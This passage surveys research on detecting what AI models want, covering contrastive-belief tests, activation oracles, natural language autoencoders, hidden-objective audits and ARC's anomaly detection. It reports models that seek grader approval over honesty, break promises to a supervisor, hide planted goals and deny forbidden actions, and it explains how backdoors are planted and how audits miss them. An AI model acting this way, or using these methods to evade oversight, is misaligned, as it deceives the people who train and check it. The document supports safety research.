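The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described their grader's preferences as established fact. Telling a model these preferences directly is unreliable, because it may disbelieve the claim or recognize that it is being tested. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the models could not copy that behavior from them.

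The researchers first tried changing beliefs about only one party, which failed. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The final method therefore gives two parties opposite preferences. One copy of a model learns, for example, that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and another copy learns the reverse. The shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

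grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. One that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way. They also tested a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

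They then applied the test to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

The same pattern appeared when honesty was at stake. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the work. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

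| What the model had learned | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A test that measured only its honesty could have been very misleading about what it wanted.

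This evidence comes from one training run without safety training, so it doesn't show that the assistant preferences Gilg and colleagues measured are predictions of approval. Researchers could test that by applying a preference probe to both copies of a model. If the probe's score for a coding style rose when the grader supposedly liked it, even though users did not, the probe would be measuring approval at least in part. Neither study ran this test. There is some evidence that models represent their graders internally. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some in which the model had not mentioned grading.

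The researchers could write the documents, tasks and scoring rule before training began, then apply them to each checkpoint. But the test assumes that the model's concept of a grader matches the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues think this is likely for graders, users and developers, because representing all three is useful to a capable model. They are less sure it will remain true if much longer reinforcement learning reshapes a model's concepts. A future model might also realize that someone had implanted the beliefs and hide its reaction.

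The test also can't show why a model wants approval. One model might value a high score for its own sake, while another might seek it only to keep its developers from changing its real goals. Both would follow the grader in every comparison, and their behavior might differ only once no grader could affect them.

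## Can a second model be trained to read the finished AI?

Each detector described so far measures only what its designers built it to measure. A detector that took questions in plain language would be more convenient for finding out, for example, why an AI wants approval. Language models already answer questions about text and images, and researchers have trained some to answer questions about activations. Such a model is a reporter in Christiano and colleagues' sense. As with a probe, designers can write the training recipe in advance and run it on the finished AI.

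Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 and called it LatentQA. They trained a model to answer questions about the instructions another model had received. Other researchers trained readers for single subjects, such as what a model believes about its user. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to train one reader to answer any kind of question.

### How an activation oracle works

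An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the AI that researchers want to read. Suppose the target has processed a movie review and the researchers want to know whether the review is positive. They record the target's activations at three tokens in layer 18, then give the oracle this prompt:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The three separate question marks are placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activation hᵢ at each placeholder to

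hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here vᵢ is an activation recorded from the target, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales vᵢ to the length of hᵢ before adding it, so the oracle receives the direction of each recorded activation but not its length. The oracle's input does not include the review, and it writes its answer in ordinary words.

The training data for the oracle has three parts. In the first, the target has received an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about how the assistant behaves. The second consists of seven standard classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions. In the third, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. This task needs no labels, because any text supplies the answers. The full set has about a million examples, and training an oracle for a model with 8 billion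 parameters takes ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

Starting from a copy is attractive when the target's framework is unfamiliar, because the copy already has the target's concepts and training only has to teach it to put them into words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models learned to describe their own internal features better than other models learned to describe those same features. Later oracles mostly keep this design and change the data they are given. For instance, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) feeds the oracle activations from several layers at once and trains it on text that the target wrote.

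### Models with planted secrets

To test an oracle properly, researchers need to ask about information that the target has but its prompt does not reveal. Cywiński and colleagues built suitable targets in 2025. Twenty "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. Other models act on the user's gender but deny knowing it, and a third kind follows coded instructions in its prompt without mentioning them.

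Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on the original models, then applied them unchanged to the secret-keeping copies. The oracle named the Taboo word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For the coded instructions, the oracle scored 59 percent and the earlier method 52 percent. The oracles also matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of the three kinds of secret. The strongest black-box method had the model write the user's next message, starting with words like "The secret is".

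In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle about Maria's favorite food or sport. Oracles for the open models were right about 14 percent of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35 percent. When a model is willing to answer, asking it directly can work much better than using an oracle. The open models themselves answered over 80 percent of such questions correctly.

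These low scores are still useful evidence, because an oracle can do well on easier tests by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text, which researchers call text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) showed that, on some tests, a reader did as well from the target's input as from its activations. Text inversion can't explain success with planted secrets. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three models with different secret words, and a related kind of reader produced three different answers.

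### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles usually guess when they have little to go on. The question can also suggest a plausible answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by 10 percent. When one researcher asked an oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a story about memorable brand names.

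Their own method asks no questions. It trains two copies of the target together. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that bring the reconstruction ĥ closer to the original h. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

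FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. The autoencoders in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Nobody has to label what an activation means, which seems ideal for an unfamiliar framework, but both copies train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 before the reinforcement learning. The researchers asked Opus to imagine what a language model reading the text would be thinking about. In early runs without this initial training, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The descriptions are readable because the verbalizer first learned to imitate Opus's plausible guesses.

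### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the automated graders used in training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for acting on 47 of these biases and for concealing why. The model also acted on biases that this training had never rewarded, so it had apparently learned a general goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

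*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams used the model's internals along with other methods, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues believe that earlier successes on this model depended crucially on access to its training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an AI agent as the investigator. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. The researchers trained the autoencoder on ordinary text that never mentioned the invented study. Agents limited to talking to the model and using the autoencoder succeeded only about 12 to 15 percent of the time, but this was four to five times the rate of the baselines. The researchers had not reliably seen success with other tools, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

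Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did not need the autoencoder, since they found the Oxford study almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases, but not the idea of reward models that connected them. With a new AI, designers wouldn't know beforehand which layer to read.

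*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison, because its 56 models are open to anyone. They have 14 hidden behaviors, such as loyalty to Russia's interests or skepticism about AI regulation. For each behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues planted it either with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it. They then used a milder or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the average success rates:

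| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Pushing the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are just unusual ways of questioning the model. Tools that use the model's internals, including activation oracles, helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The agents sometimes followed false leads from a noisy tool instead of continuing to ask good questions.

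Oracles did very well in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs by conversation alone and 14 times with an oracle. But two of the questioning tools succeeded 15 times. On this evidence, questioning tools work better than reading activations, at least while models' preferences still show in what they write. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied medical models with planted biases and found a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a model put its bias into words and how often black-box audits found it. A model whose text never revealed its bias would be a fairer test of an oracle.

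### Is the description true?

The autoencoders' descriptions contain many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split descriptions into individual claims and compared them with the text the target had read. In four autoencoders that Anthropic released, 76 to 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

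The same descriptions were also informative enough that a judge given only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur across neighboring tokens. They therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and distrust specific details.

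A more basic limit is that checking a description against the text can't show whether a claim that goes beyond the text is invented or a real discovery. Suppose a model writes an omelette recipe and the description mentions "known reward model biases". Nothing in the recipe supports that claim, yet it is what an auditor hopes to find. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make their reader easier to check by first reconstructing the source text from the activation, then having a separate model answer questions about it. People can inspect the reconstructed text, but the answers are limited to what it contains.

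Reconstruction was supposed to check the descriptions independently, since a false one should make the activation harder to rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though not reliably enough to judge single claims. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made little difference, so the two copies had probably not developed a secret code.

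But better reconstruction does not make the descriptions more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Dingeto also found cases where the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim. The reward requires only that the reconstructor can use the words. De Blanc's program had a similar problem with the two closed boxes, where a good fit did not guarantee the right translation.

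Lek and colleagues also show that a true description can earn nothing. Suppose all activations have length 1, and let μ be the average of the activations that are compatible with a description. The smallest average squared error the reconstructor can achieve is then

2 − 2‖μ‖

If four equally likely activations point left, right, up and down, the description "it is horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstruction error is the same as with no description. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up using the description. If the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", the description improves the reconstruction by ruling out "up", and so earns a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims.

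Researchers can also test a description by changing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with a rhyme that fit the new plan.

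In a second experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, even though the edit never mentioned odd numbers. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used. However, the model's original behavior depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. A successful edit also supports only the part of the description that was edited. Sutter and colleagues' experiments with invented grammar showed that an intervention can even work through a variable that the network doesn't normally use.

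Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that suspicion. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety and capability tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made test prompts more realistic. On seven of the 16 tests, more than 5 percent of the transcripts had descriptions that mentioned testing even though the model never voiced any suspicion. The researchers consider these rates useful for comparisons, but not a measure of the model's actual level of suspicion.

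Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran the newest tests in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. The model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model had but could not report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so these tests would not work on a strong model.

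Scores for identifying a book's period and for revealing methods of calculation rose early in training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing also added a short final stage in which a judge model penalized verifiably false claims. This made the descriptions more accurate with little loss elsewhere, except that they became worse at revealing concepts the researchers had inserted. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

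### When there is no word for it

Even an honest reader can only use words it has learned. If an AI's own category covered most diamonds and some glass, a reader might well write "diamond", because that would usually be close enough. A long description could be more accurate, but only if training rewarded the reader for the added accuracy. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. That remainder may include noise, the effects of poor training, and concepts the reader has no words for, but the FVE alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

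*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a limit besides human language. It distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can express, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for specific concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model with a planted trigger for bad behavior may be unable to name the trigger, even though other tools can detect it. Since the reader is a copy of that model, it might have the same problem.

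People know the answers to all of the oracle's training questions, so the oracle could also learn to act as a human simulator in the cases that matter most. The autoencoder isn't trained on such answers, but its first descriptions imitate a model's guesses about what another model would find important. Neither method trains the reading model on concepts that people lack.

### Do planted goals resemble unplanned ones?

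Most of this evidence comes from behaviors that researchers planted so that they would know the right answer, but there are reasons to think it applies more widely. Anthropic's model acquired its goal partly by drawing its own conclusions from text about graders, which could also happen in ordinary training. Autoencoders have also helped explain behavior that nobody planted. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model thought the user was really a Russian speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer. In another case, a model used a forbidden macro and added a line of code denying it. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, though the model had written nothing about one.

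Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, are more skeptical. They point out that Claude Opus could guess the causes in the published autoencoder case studies from a description of the behavior alone. They built a larger test from unexpected behaviors in real conversations. In one example, Gemma misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts.

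In the test, an AI agent sees a conversation and must predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behavior. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two main target models, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better ways to use them.

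Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. A planted secret shows up as something out of place, such as the idea of a moon in a conversation that never mentions one. The cause of an unplanned behavior is often already in the prompt, and the auditor lacks the connection between the two. The autoencoder's descriptions included that connection for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered. The researchers' experiments also cast some doubt on the advantage of using a copy, because after training on the same data, another model could predict a model's behavior as well as the model itself could.

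Even among planted behaviors, the method of planting makes a large difference. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models a preference for Italian food, false beliefs about baking or a habit of mentioning submarines. They used several training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then gave activation oracles the difference between each model's activations and those of the model it came from. These are the average rates at which an investigator identified the quirk from the oracle's answers:

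| How the model acquired the quirk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All direct training methods, on average | 41.1% |
| Researchers worked it into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| The model learned from the outputs of another model with the quirk | 16.3% |

The second method most resembles the way a goal might arise by accident, and it was among the hardest to read. Ordinary planted behaviors are probably easier to read because fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves a concentrated trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolated planted behaviors by keeping only the largest single direction in the change to each set of weights. Szablewski and colleagues expect goals that form earlier in training to be even harder to find. For such goals, there may also be no clean earlier model for comparison, which most of the strongest results depended on. The models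 in their study had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so larger models with more serious goals might give different results.

An unfamiliar framework would be a greater change than any change made in these tests. Moons, Italian food and reward model biases all have names, and planting them changed what the models did far more than which concepts they had, so an oracle trained on the original model could still read the altered copy. Researchers could run a harder test by teaching a model an invented, unnamed category, giving it a goal that depends on that category, and checking whether a model trained to read it describes the category correctly or substitutes the nearest familiar word.

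## Can a detector raise an alarm without translating anything?

A reader that answers in words has trouble with concepts that have no name. Designers could avoid this problem by checking whether the AI produced an output for the same internal reason as usual, without asking for a description of that reason. Christiano proposed this method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022).

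### The usual reason

Suppose a predictor forecasts what several cameras in the SmartVault will show. The designers collect cases in which nobody tampered with anything, so the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. They then look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts these pictures. The explanation has to refer to the predictor's weights and inputs, because "We trained it to be accurate" is true but doesn't help classify a new case.

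For a predictor that models physics in detail, the explanation might be that the atoms in a diamond keep their arrangement despite small disturbances, so the diamond reflects light in the same way from one moment to the next, and the cameras record that light. When the predictor forecasts another picture of the diamond, a program checks whether every step still applies. ARC considers three thefts that would leave the picture unchanged:

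| What the predictor expects | Step that no longer applies |
|---|---|
| A robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video | The same atoms reflect the light in both frames |
| A robber tampers with the cameras | The cameras record light from the diamond |
| A robber swaps the diamond for a copy that is identical atom for atom | The atoms were subject only to small disturbances |

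A robber who left every step intact would arguably not have stolen the diamond.

The designers only have to recognize a picture of a diamond, which is easy because they understand the output. They don't have to find the predictor's variable for the diamond. A simpler predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object that stays where it is. Its explanation would be different, but the program would use that explanation in the same way. If the designers knew how to find and test explanations, they could write the whole procedure before the AI exists.

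Let f(x) be a number calculated from the AI's output on an input x, such as how clearly the predicted video shows a diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the test measures how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in the trusted cases.

Suppose f is the sum of two internal quantities, a and b. In the trusted cases, a averages 5 and b is always 0. If a new input gives a = 8 and b = 0, f is 3 above its trusted average, and the usual mechanism accounts for the whole difference. If another gives a = 0 and b = 8, the difference is still 3, but it consists of −5 from the usual mechanism and +8 from one that was never active in the trusted cases. The output is 8 both times, but only the second input should raise an alarm. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method ignores a strange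 input if the AI handles it normally.

### Heuristic explanations and surprise

A proof would be the safest kind of explanation, but proofs about neural networks tend to be either very long or very weak. For a small transformer, researchers could find the exact accuracy by checking every input, or prove in one line that its accuracy is at least 0 percent. Proofs of intermediate length gave bounds of intermediate strength. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interactions among the network's parts, even those that hardly matter, and these allowances add up and weaken the result.

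ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) suggests heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation assumes that the parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and gives a best estimate. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody has found a pattern in the digits either, so the estimate is 1/10. Unlike a proven result, this estimate may change if someone finds a pattern.

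To compare explanations, ARC counts how surprising the behavior is in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the things that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the behavior still is once we know the explanation.

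ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs go into both a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. These are four attempts to explain why:

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
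| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss. It takes one bit to specify that the final gate is an OR gate. An OR gate outputs "true" for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so this reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and reduces the total surprise by only slightly more than that. Together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, however, it shows that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half, so the final gate computes "A or not A", which is always true.

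The totals depend on what the alternatives were. For example, noticing the OR gate adds one bit only if the only alternative was AND and the two were equally likely. But the method gives a usable way to decide what counts as an explanation. If a network has memorized a list of facts, the list is a good enough explanation unless another has a lower total. The method should also discourage the overly powerful maps that Sutter and colleagues studied, since any adjustment needed to make a map fit would count toward its surprise.

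People can follow this explanation of the circuit, but they don't need to. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC expects the explanation of a neural network may be as large as the network and as hard to read. One program would find the explanation, for instance by adjusting the explanation's free parameters to reduce the total surprise, and another would use it. ARC wants a complete explanation that an algorithm can use, while most researchers who study the insides of networks want a partial one that people can understand. Since an algorithm would use ARC's explanation, it doesn't matter whether the AI's concepts have human names.

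### Tests on models with a hidden rule

ARC recommended testing the idea on backdoors, which are triggers that make a model misbehave. The defender gets clean examples and must flag inputs that activate the backdoor. In the hardest version, the defender must choose a detection algorithm before the attacker creates the backdoor. This is close to the position of someone writing a detector before the AI's concepts are known.

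Since nobody can find heuristic explanations for language models yet, researchers have tested simpler methods that look for statistically unusual activations. EleutherAI, a research group, tested them on "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt names Alice but follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* (2024) reports on detectors that estimate how changes inside the network would affect its answer. These come closer to examining the reasons for the model's answer, but none consistently beat detectors that look only at activations. The group had better results when it scored test cases in batches instead of one at a time. Standard methods easily detected adversarial images, which are pictures altered to fool a classifier, but the group did not test whether an attacker could also fool the detectors.

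Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, noticed that a detector could succeed on the original test just by recognizing the name Alice, so they used 16 names for each character. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice character's names, then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names for each character. This made detection harder on most tasks, and much harder on some.

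One of their detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from its average in the trusted cases, relative to how much it normally varies. If an activation averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 has a distance of 4. With many activations at once, the calculation also takes account of how they vary together. The local outlier factor instead compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbors are. These are the average AUCs for telling Bob's cases from Alice's:

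| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with unlabeled test cases available during training | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Estimated effects on the answer, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Estimated effects on the answer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |

The first detector has an advantage that designers would lack if they had to catch misbehavior the first time it happened. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the five arithmetic tasks, the average score across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other five, Llama's averages were between 0.42 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

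Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule on three of those five tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. But it had learned the rule for city populations and for judging sentiment, and detection failed on those two tasks as well. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. Llama was also the more capable of the two models. If detection generally gets harder as models improve, that would be a serious problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

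It is also doubtful that the successful detectors detected reasons. Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector's scores across tasks and layers correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with those of a detector based on sparse autoencoders. All three worked well where the activations for Alice and Bob formed clearly separate clusters. A model's activations could separate the two characters simply because they represent who is speaking. Most of the detectors also did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer than on questions where their answers differ. That could mean that they responded to the faulty rule even when it happened to give the correct answer, or that they responded only to the kind of name.

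EleutherAI has since made this work a lower priority. The results are fairly strong evidence against relying on simple outlier detection when the stakes are high. They are weaker evidence against ARC's proposal, because none of the detectors had an explanation to check.

### Objections to the plan

The condition that catches an atom-for-atom copy would also catch harmless events. Suppose an earthquake throws the diamond to the floor and a robot arm puts it back. The usual explanation fails because the diamond has undergone more than a small disturbance, even though nobody has stolen it. Critics of ARC's plan expect such false alarms to be common, since no training set can include every new tool or accident, while its supporters expect only much stranger events to cause them. Without a working algorithm, it is hard to say who is right.

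One possible remedy relies on incomplete tampering often leaving inconsistent evidence. If a program deletes half the steps of a plan that would fool two cameras, one may show the diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. Deleting half the steps of an honest plan may lead to a theft, but the cameras will still agree. This method fails if the robber is also trying to fool the cameras, because half of an honest defense might protect only one camera. It also isn't clear how to delete half of a step like "hire someone to do it".

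Another objection is that finding an explanation may take too much computation. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC notes that most cryptographers believe anyone can scramble a program so thoroughly that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from the code except how it behaves. If training could produce a network like that, inspecting the finished weights would not explain it. ARC therefore wants to watch the whole training process and record each new structure as it appears. Designers would need to have the detector ready before training begins and could not add it to an already trained model. ARC hopes that building the explanation will take no more computation than training the model, which would at most double the total.

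Deciding what needs explaining is also hard. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the outside world, which no analysis of the network can derive. Researchers must therefore take some such facts as given. But if they also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, they will miss the deception that the explanation was supposed to reveal. An explanation that covers common behavior thoroughly might also leave out rare behavior, because rare behavior has little effect on the model's average performance.

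ARC has given a clearer answer to this since 2025. It now plans to learn facts about the environment from data but to explain everything the network computes from them. Winer justifies the difference by pointing out that training has optimized the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized the world to do so. Designers can safely use samples to learn how often people ask for help with homework, but not to learn whether the model is trustworthy. As for rare behavior, Christiano says that ARC wants to capture all the structure a model has learned and leave only unstructured details for extra computation. This position is more consistent, but it requires much more complete explanations than before.

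Winer's most damaging remark is that nobody has turned the idea of a good result "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer can't describe how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many colleagues are still optimistic about it, but it is now an optional part of the agenda and mostly on hold.

### From alarms to estimates

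ARC now concentrates on a problem it can state more precisely, which is estimating how often a model will produce a catastrophic output. It assumes designers have a slow but reliable program that decides whether an output is catastrophic. Running the model on random inputs won't reveal how often catastrophes occur if they are extremely rare.

An explanation could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. In an example from ARC, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, using about three million samples in total.

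If N random runs of a model give results with variance V, their average has an expected squared error of V/N. ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, there is an estimator that is at least this accurate with about the same amount of computation, if it also receives an explanation not much longer than the network's list of weights. The estimator has to achieve this on average over many questions about the network, because an explanation for only one question could simply contain the answer.

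The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term that ARC has not fully defined. Roughly, it must not assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and the default estimate of its average output is 0. A program checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Someone relying on samples would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/1,024, or about 0.098, until given an explanation of why the other outputs should also be 1. This caution is appropriate for a model that might behave well only on the cases people check.

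For simple networks with random weights, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes algorithms that calculate a network's properties directly from its weights, without running it many times. According to Winer, one such algorithm estimates a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does.

Trained networks are much harder, because training adds structure that an estimator has to account for. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC studied three of them closely, and fully understands the smallest but not the largest. Leading language models have billions of times as many parameters.

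### Christiano's two bets

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes a plan to find explanations of how a model behaves during training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then train it on a loss that includes those predictions. Because this loss would depend on how the model arrives at its answers, it might distinguish a model that is honest from one that is honest only while being trained, which ordinary training can't do.

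The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Christiano considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behavior isn't much harder than training the network to behave that way. Christiano gives this less than even odds.

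Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. If the technical bets are wrong, Christiano thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

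The argument for working on such a long shot is that current methods might stop working. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that they fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover slightly, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent AI.

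### What an alarm can reveal about preferences

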